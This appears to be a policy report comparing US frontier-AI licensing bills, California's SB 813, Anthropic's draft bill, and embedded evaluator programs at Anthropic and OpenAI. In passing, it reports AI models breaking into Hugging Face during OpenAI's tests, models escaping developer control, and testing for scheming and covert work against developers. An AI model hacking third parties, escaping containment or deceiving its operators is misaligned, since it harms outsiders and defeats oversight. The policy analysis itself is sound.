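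This is a true license, unlike the European Union's system, because releasing a model without approval would be unlawful. How much a slow regulator would delay a launch depends on whether an unanswered application counts as refused or approved.

The approval requirement applies at release, so it doesn't cover training and internal use, which Anderljung and colleagues wanted a development license to cover. Smith (2024) mentions in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a deployment license could partly address this if it depended on how safely and securely the developer trained the model. That would give developers a reason to take care during training, but refusing the license afterward wouldn't recover stolen weights.

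Schiff had also considered the earlier stages. In September, he called truly independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and he wanted a law to require every company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

### How the administration already influences releases

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The June 2026 executive order asked developers to submit powerful models voluntarily for a 30-day review before launch, but within weeks the administration's approach looked a lot like mandatory licensing.

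The Commerce Department placed an export control order on Anthropic that forced it to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Late that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied, but said publicly that this kind of gatekeeping shouldn't become the default.

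In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the latest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The official may have been distinguishing between approving a model and approving its customers, but the distinction makes little difference to a company that can't sell to a customer until the government agrees.

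The administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies got a preview that open-source developers largely missed.

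A licensing statute would partly formalize what the administration already does. The administration has influenced who gets access to new models and when, and a company that has seen a competitor receive an export order will find it hard to refuse a request. But a company that releases a model without the voluntary review breaks no licensing law, and it can't read the criteria in advance or appeal against a request. A statute would give the government a firmer power to refuse permission. It could also restrain officials more than current practice does, because they would have to apply the same written rules to every developer.

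### Government evaluators and the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. It is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican supporter.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Testing this early would cover internal use before release, which a license for release alone would miss. Using government evaluators would also avoid relying on an assessor that might want the developer's business. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

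The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let it ban fully automated AI research.

The regulator would have to set the limits, and some would be much easier to enforce than others. Suppose CAISI ruled that the length of the software tasks a company's best model can complete may no more than double every six months. Testers would have to agree on the tasks and on what counts as completing one, and the company wouldn't know whether it had broken the limit until it had trained the model. A cap on the computing power used for research is easier to check, but a company that found a better algorithm could still improve its models quickly without exceeding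 the cap.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the models caused the harm during OpenAI's own tests. Liability gives a company a reason to fix dangers that the official standard missed. It deters less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would include civil penalties, and its sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

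Most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but for the first year and a half the government would lack the routine testing it needs to decide when to issue them.

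A practical reason for the wait is that CAISI isn't ready for this work. A November wire story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes it as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and whose staff report to the White House. Smith argues that a licensing body needs in-house machine-learning experts, in-house computing resources and, perhaps above all, speed. A regulator that had to hire evaluators for every frontier company at once would struggle to meet all three needs in its first year.

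### Transparency, audits and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23.

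The July version sorted developers into three tiers. According to a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP was a "frontier developer" and had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer also had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. A "very large" developer had further duties involving independent verification organizations.

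The July bill counts what a company spends, so it would cover some laboratories that California's $500 million revenue test exempts from the heaviest duties in that state's law. For example, a laboratory with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on development would be a large developer under the bill. A laboratory that had spent the same amount but sold nothing would still fall outside both the bill's definition and California's heaviest duties.

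The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It would also have directed an under secretary of commerce to license the auditors, called verification organizations, but developers would not have needed this license.

Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though the two are still talking. The revised bill lets the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards. This is a little awkward, because a developer could follow every rule, pass its audit and still be ordered to stop.

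### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing framework in 2023, introduced a different kind of bill on September 29, 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would make the Department of Energy, rather than Commerce, responsible for evaluating AI risks. Smith describes this choice as a trade-off, since Energy has the national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets, while Commerce has been building expertise in testing AI models.

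The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This prevents the regulator from expanding its own authority, but it also means that a dangerous model trained with less compute would stay outside the program until Congress acted.

A developer above the threshold would have to take part in a federal testing program and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. The duty would begin when the developer takes steps to start a training run. Anyone who released a covered model without complying, including as open source, would pay at least $1 million a day.

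The program would have to start within 90 days of enactment. It would run standardized, classified tests for dangers such as loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "scheming", in which a model deceives its operators. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks.

The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, and it doesn't say that the Secretary must approve the model. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The ban on release therefore mainly forces companies to submit to testing.

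This weakness matters less because the program is meant to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. This partly answers Guha and colleagues' objection to licensing without agreed tests, since officials would have up to a year to work on the tests first. The program would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

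The bill's definitions suit research better than enforcement. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French would count. Researchers can record such a failure, but a regulator couldn't sensibly refuse permission over something so minor.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns on extinction risks from AI, called the bill an "exciting step" with a handful of small issues. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day the senators introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own principles for regulation in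 October 2026, which include a federal role in testing. She may chair the committee from January, so Congress could still consider compulsory testing if the bill fails.

### One model under four bills

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has grown to $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over the past three years. It has just trained a model, Kestrel, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In Larkfield's own tests, Kestrel broke into a simulated company network without help. Larkfield wants to let its researchers use Kestrel for two months and then sell access to the public. In this example, the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts both class Kestrel as an advanced model.

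The MONITOR Act's approval requirement wouldn't stop the two months of internal use. Before the launch, a verification organization would evaluate Kestrel, and Larkfield would have to wait for permission. Larkfield would have to address the hacking result, among other concerns.

If the SAFE AI Act were fully in force, government evaluators would test Kestrel before Larkfield's researchers started using it. The model would have to meet the government's standard for cyber risk. Even then, CAISI could limit how much Larkfield relied on Kestrel to build its successor.

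The FRONTIER Act would require less before a launch. Larkfield is a large developer under the July thresholds, so it would have to publish a framework, hire an auditor and report any catastrophic risk from using the model internally. It could then launch Kestrel unless the government intervened.

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, Larkfield would have to give the Energy Department whatever the department requested and let it test the model. If Larkfield launched Kestrel without cooperating, it would be fined at least $1 million a day, or $90 million over 90 days. That minimum is roughly 60 percent of Larkfield's revenue of about $1.6 million a day. A company earning $50 million a day would lose 2 percent and might decide to pay, though a court could impose more than the minimum.

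| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates Kestrel | Private verification organizations | Government staff inside Larkfield | Private assessors | The Energy Department |
| What Larkfield needs before release | Government approval | To meet federal standards | To meet its reporting and audit duties | To take part in federal testing |
| Can the government stop the release? | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, by order | Yes, by order | Only if Larkfield doesn't cooperate |

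The SAFE AI Act would control Kestrel most closely. The MONITOR Act may still be the bigger obstacle at launch, because officials could stop a model by withholding approval, whereas a blocking order would require them to act. A reckless company would probably fear the evaluators more than the wait for approval, which would probably worry a careful company in a hurry more.

### The case for standards set by government

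On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about the AI legislation the Senate was drafting. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Reuters had reported that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models, but also to override state laws.

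The main request in the letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was that government, rather than AI companies, should set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards. It also included requests for compulsory independent evaluations before internal and external deployment, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies were following their own commitments. California's complaint against OpenAI, filed two months later, supports the first point by alleging that the company withheld details of some incidents from investigators.

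The signatories also argued that transparency is not enough without binding standards. A weak safeguard is itself a violation only if it fails to meet a standard set outside the company.

The letter doesn't propose a license, and binding standards can exist without one. The US government sets safety standards for new cars, but manufacturers certify their own compliance and start selling. Regulators test some cars afterward and can order recalls. This works tolerably for cars because a recall can fix most of them. It would work much worse for an AI model whose weights are public, which is the best reason to add an approval step to the standard.

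Of the three recent bills, the SAFE AI draft comes closest to meeting the letter's criteria, while the FRONTIER Act fails the main one. The signatories argue convincingly that companies shouldn't write the rules, but less convincingly that the government can write good ones yet. Companies might also face rules that change with the president's preferences if the staff who draft the standards answer to the White House.

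### Innovation and competition with China

Opponents of strict federal rules worry most about slowing AI development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that had come to fear the chilling effect of overregulation. Even supporters of the FRONTIER Act promoted it partly as limited regulation. One supporter, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, praised it for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates" and sparing smaller innovators federal red tape.

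One argument against licensing is that if American companies must wait for permission while Chinese companies don't, the delay will reduce any lead the Americans have. Customers abroad may then choose Chinese models, and the US military may lose an advantage. Smith, who supports considering licenses, accepts that overbroad restrictions could damage America's global position in AI.

The damage a license does depends on what it stops. If Larkfield waits two months to sell Kestrel, it loses revenue, but its researchers can keep using the model and training the next one, so the national lead in technology would shrink by much less than two months. A license to begin training, or a limit on how fast capabilities may grow, would slow the technology itself. The objection is therefore much stronger against the SAFE AI Act's growth limits than against approval at release.

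China's own approval process helps the American advocates less than it seems to, because it doesn't hold up a company's research.

Licensing could protect the American lead over China in one respect, by making models harder to steal. Theft is part of the competition, and a lead of several months is worth little if a competitor can copy the model. Smith suggests requiring licensees to have secure facilities and protect their model weights.

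Delay still has drawbacks, but the argument from competition supports short deadlines and narrow thresholds better than it supports having no approval requirement, unless one thinks the risk of catastrophe is very small. People who disagree about that risk will probably keep disagreeing about the bills.

### How clearly Congress must delegate the power

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for decisions of great economic and political significance. Licensing the AI industry would almost certainly be such a decision, so the president couldn't expect the Commerce Department to create a licensing system under a general power to set technical standards. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court added that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear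 law means, instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

These rulings threaten vague laws more than strong ones. Congress can address this risk by stating plainly in the law that nobody may release a covered model without approval. The Risk Evaluation Act is more open to legal challenge. If the Energy Secretary interpreted "participate in the program" as waiting for a satisfactory result, a developer would have a good chance of persuading a court that Congress hadn't given the Secretary that power.

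Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and a law that let officials refuse any model for any reason might not contain one. But the requirement is mild in practice. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for giving an agency too much discretion since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A bill that specifies the dangers and how the regulator must weigh them would probably survive. A power to limit growth in capabilities needs a stated purpose even more, because it interferes more with a company's work.

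A bill that relies on private verification organizations should leave the regulator free to reject their findings. In the same 2025 case, the Court accepted a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy because the agency kept the final say.

### The First Amendment and approval before publication

The Cato Institute objects that the permits in the Center for AI Policy's bill are a "prior restraint", and the same objection applies to the MONITOR Act. American courts are far more suspicious of rules that require permission to speak than of rules that punish speech afterward. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified stopping them.

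Computer code can be speech. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software without an export license, holding that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government loosened its rules before a new decision. A developer publishing model weights would still cite the ruling's reasoning.

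The main reply is that a model performs tasks as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their message. A rule about whether a model can break into computer networks looks like a rule about function, so courts would probably judge it more leniently than a rule about ideas.

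This reply works better for some dangers than for others. A test for "harmful manipulation" requires officials to decide which persuasion is harmful, which is much closer to judging speech. A test of political content like China's would have almost no chance in an American court. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

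The strength of the speech objection also depends on when a license is required. A company that uses a model internally publishes nothing, so rules on internal use face the weakest objection. Selling access to a hosted model looks more like selling a product. Releasing weights for anyone to study looks most like ordinary publication, but the government's safety argument is also strongest there, because it can't recall the weights.

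Congress could reduce the risk by adding procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and get a prompt ruling. Licensing normally requires the developer to prove that its model is safe. If judges treated the MONITOR Act as a censorship law and applied all of the *Freedman* requirements, the regulator would instead have to prove in court that the model should be blocked, which could remove much of the advantage of licensing.

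### Due process for a refused developer

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law. For a developer, due process mostly means being told the rules and the reasons for a decision, and having a fair chance to respond. A company that already holds a license has a stronger claim to these protections than a first-time applicant, because the government would be taking away something the company already has.

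Vague licensing standards are the easiest to challenge in court. In 2012, the Supreme Court set aside penalties against two television networks because regulators hadn't given them fair notice that brief swearing and nudity broke the rules. A developer refused a license for being "unacceptably dangerous" could make a similar argument. The regulator's best defense would be a published list of tests and required results, which is another reason to settle the standard before the first application.

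Publishing everything about the tests would help developers train their models to pass, and some tests for weapons have to stay secret. A 2014 case offers a compromise. The president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it, but had no right to see the classified evidence. Similarly, an AI regulator could tell a developer which danger a test found and how serious it was without revealing the questions.

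The SAFE AI Act's emergency halting orders could be defended in court if the developer gets a hearing within days or weeks. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. Fines may have to go through a court from the start. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose civil penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The ruling doesn't cover every kind of federal fine, but a cautious drafter would let the AI regulator refuse a license itself and require it to sue to collect a penalty.

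Developers have fewer of these protections under the powers the administration uses now. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual federal rules on agency procedure and court review. Unless Congress adds a similar exemption to the MONITOR Act, a developer refused under that act could challenge the decision in court more easily than one that received an export order like Anthropic's.

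## Private evaluators as certifiers

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would have private verification organizations examine models, while officials would keep the power to block a release. An older proposal would give private bodies much more of the job, including choosing the safety rules. Government agencies struggle to hire experts in frontier AI and to update their rules quickly, and the proposal's supporters hope private firms and nonprofits would do better at both.

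### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that companies buy regulation from competing private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators could be businesses or nonprofits and would choose their own methods, such as monitoring hardware or risk assessment software.

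The private regulators would compete on price and convenience, but not on leniency. Hadfield and Clark's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that to get and keep a license, a private regulator must show that it achieves the outcomes the government requires. If it fails the government's tests, it risks losing the license.

In this scheme, the private regulator holds the license, not the AI developer. But if the law bars developers from deploying a model without that regulator's approval, they still need permission to deploy.

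The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome, which is hard for catastrophes because they should be rare even under a bad regulator. Suppose a strict private regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe to one in 10,000 per developer per year, and a lax one allows one in 1,000. If each oversees ten developers for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 99 percent under the strict regulator and 90 percent under the lax one. The government could count near misses instead, such as models escaping from tests, but it would depend on developers and private regulators to report them.

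Private regulators also need the right incentives. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to compare ways for the government to reward them. A bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire. If careful inspections make companies behave, regulators earn few bounties and have less reason to invest in better tests. The paper recommends rewarding regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss unsafe behavior that they should have caught. The government would still need some expert testers of its own to find out what the regulators missed.

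### What became of California's SB 813

California considered a version of this idea in 2025, when State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes the first version, under which the attorney general would have recognized private bodies that certified AI models. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape. The plan would also have had to specify when an updated model needed a new certificate. The attorney general could have rejected a plan but not changed it.

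To get a certificate, a developer would have had to exercise "heightened care" and follow best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The private body would have developed measurable standards for both requirements and could have withdrawn the certificate from a model that stopped meeting those standards.

Certification was voluntary, and the bill offered protection from lawsuits as the reward. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, nobody would have been liable unless the misconduct was intentional. For example, if hospital staff noticed errors in the drug doses set by a certified model but kept using it, and a patient died, the family couldn't have won damages for negligence from the hospital or the developer.

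The committee's analysis objected that this would remove a strong reason to be careful. It also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract customers. The worst penalty for a bad certifier was losing its recognition. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of organizations to qualify.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version, in which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless there was evidence that the developer had not. This presumption would probably have helped developers much less than the earlier protection, because an injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

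By June 2026, SB 813 no longer included the presumption either. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two standards for AI systems, one for compliance with state law and one for developers that wanted to go beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for every industry that uses AI.

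The bill that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, did not include the commission or the two standards. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations". An organization applying for recognition proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations or pass an audit before deploying a model. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the hospital in the example could mention it but would still have to defend what its staff did.

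California's law sets up a way to recognize assessors but gives developers little reason to use them. It also sets no safety standard for models, so two recognized organizations could judge the same model by different tests. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, and quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology calling the framework a first step toward a system with more required audits. The law could still be useful if lawmakers later require more audits, because California would already have some practice in deciding who is fit to carry them out.

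### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wrote a federal bill that would make outside evaluation compulsory but set less demanding requirements for evaluators. The company had been circulating the draft in Congress when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developers they assessed, as long as it didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

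To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

That would be hard to prove for Kestrel, the hypothetical model that broke into a simulated company network in Larkfield's tests. The result suggests that Kestrel could help with a serious attack, but it doesn't show when anyone would carry one out or how much damage it would do. The MONITOR Act would let officials withhold approval until Larkfield dealt with the problem, while Anthropic's draft would let Larkfield launch Kestrel unless the government won in court.

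Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the bill would set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and would let them certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act would have the government license evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

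Critics also disliked the rules for the court. A judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or defining a safe model, so any stronger rules would have to come from Congress.

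Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. The court requirement would also be easier to defend against the objection that licensing is a prior restraint on speech, and it would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials. Anthropic had reason to want that protection after an export control order forced it to withdraw two models in June.

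According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" based on the framework the company published in June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

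The spokesperson's defense is only partly convincing. The June framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, recommended exploring a license for evaluators. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to block models that didn't meet "high standards of safety". The draft has no license for evaluators, and it lets the government block a model only when catastrophe is imminent.

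### Amodei's November plan and the charge of capture

Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

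David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and a new competitor would not. But the waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, since they have the strongest models and rivals could catch up while they waited. The charge fits the October draft better, because that bill would have shielded existing developers from state laws and made a blocking order very hard to get.

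### How evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei had already promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in a model's development.

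On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to its internal AI tools. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can remove sensitive information from their reports but can't veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its other evaluators.

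METR's first major report under these terms came out on November 5. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

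Closer access can make an evaluator's report better informed but harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's pilot study of four companies earlier in the year, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

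METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

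OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The program has four assessors. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR is examining misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training.

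Their terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and records; pre-approved employees | Two reports, with redactions; limits on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one training run | Findings, with confidential details redacted |
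| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Results on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for this kind of assessment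 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

The publication limits may matter more than the missing messages. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors may learn of a danger in an unreleased model without the public or the government finding out.

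These evaluators all write reports rather than issue certificates. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support current talk of auditing, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. METR could say that Anthropic's models had "plausibly" crossed a threshold, whereas a certifier would have had to pass or fail them.

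### When the developer chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. To prevent this, SB 813 and Anthropic's draft both ban fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still replace its assessor after a critical report. Suppose Larkfield pays its assessor $2 million a year. If the assessor expected to keep the job for five more years, being replaced would lose it $10 million in expected fees. The companies that signed the White House accord also choose their own auditors. US aviation allows an even closer relationship, since manufacturers' own staff can make some certification findings for the regulator.

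Working for free removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, though it received free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI. Both still need access, which the developers control. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a real check on a company that can end the arrangement at will. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic counts against the harshest version of this criticism, but it was fairly mild and concerned a risk that both considered low.

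The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the assessor. Larkfield then couldn't choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The European Commission can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. An official might favor assessors with convenient views, but the regulator could reduce that risk by choosing at random from a list of qualified organizations.

Under pooled fees, each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the regulator would pay the assessors from it. Anthropic's June framework suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Pooling does little if developers still choose their own assessors, so it makes most sense if the regulator also assigns them. Both remedies need a regulator that can tell good assessors from bad ones, and a shortage of that expertise in government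 was a large part of the case for private regulators.

Requiring developers to change assessors every few years would leave each assessor with less future income to protect. US law already requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. But a new team has to learn how the developer works, and few organizations are qualified to take over. METR is already assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules on later employment would also help, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a conflict of interest whoever pays the fee. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

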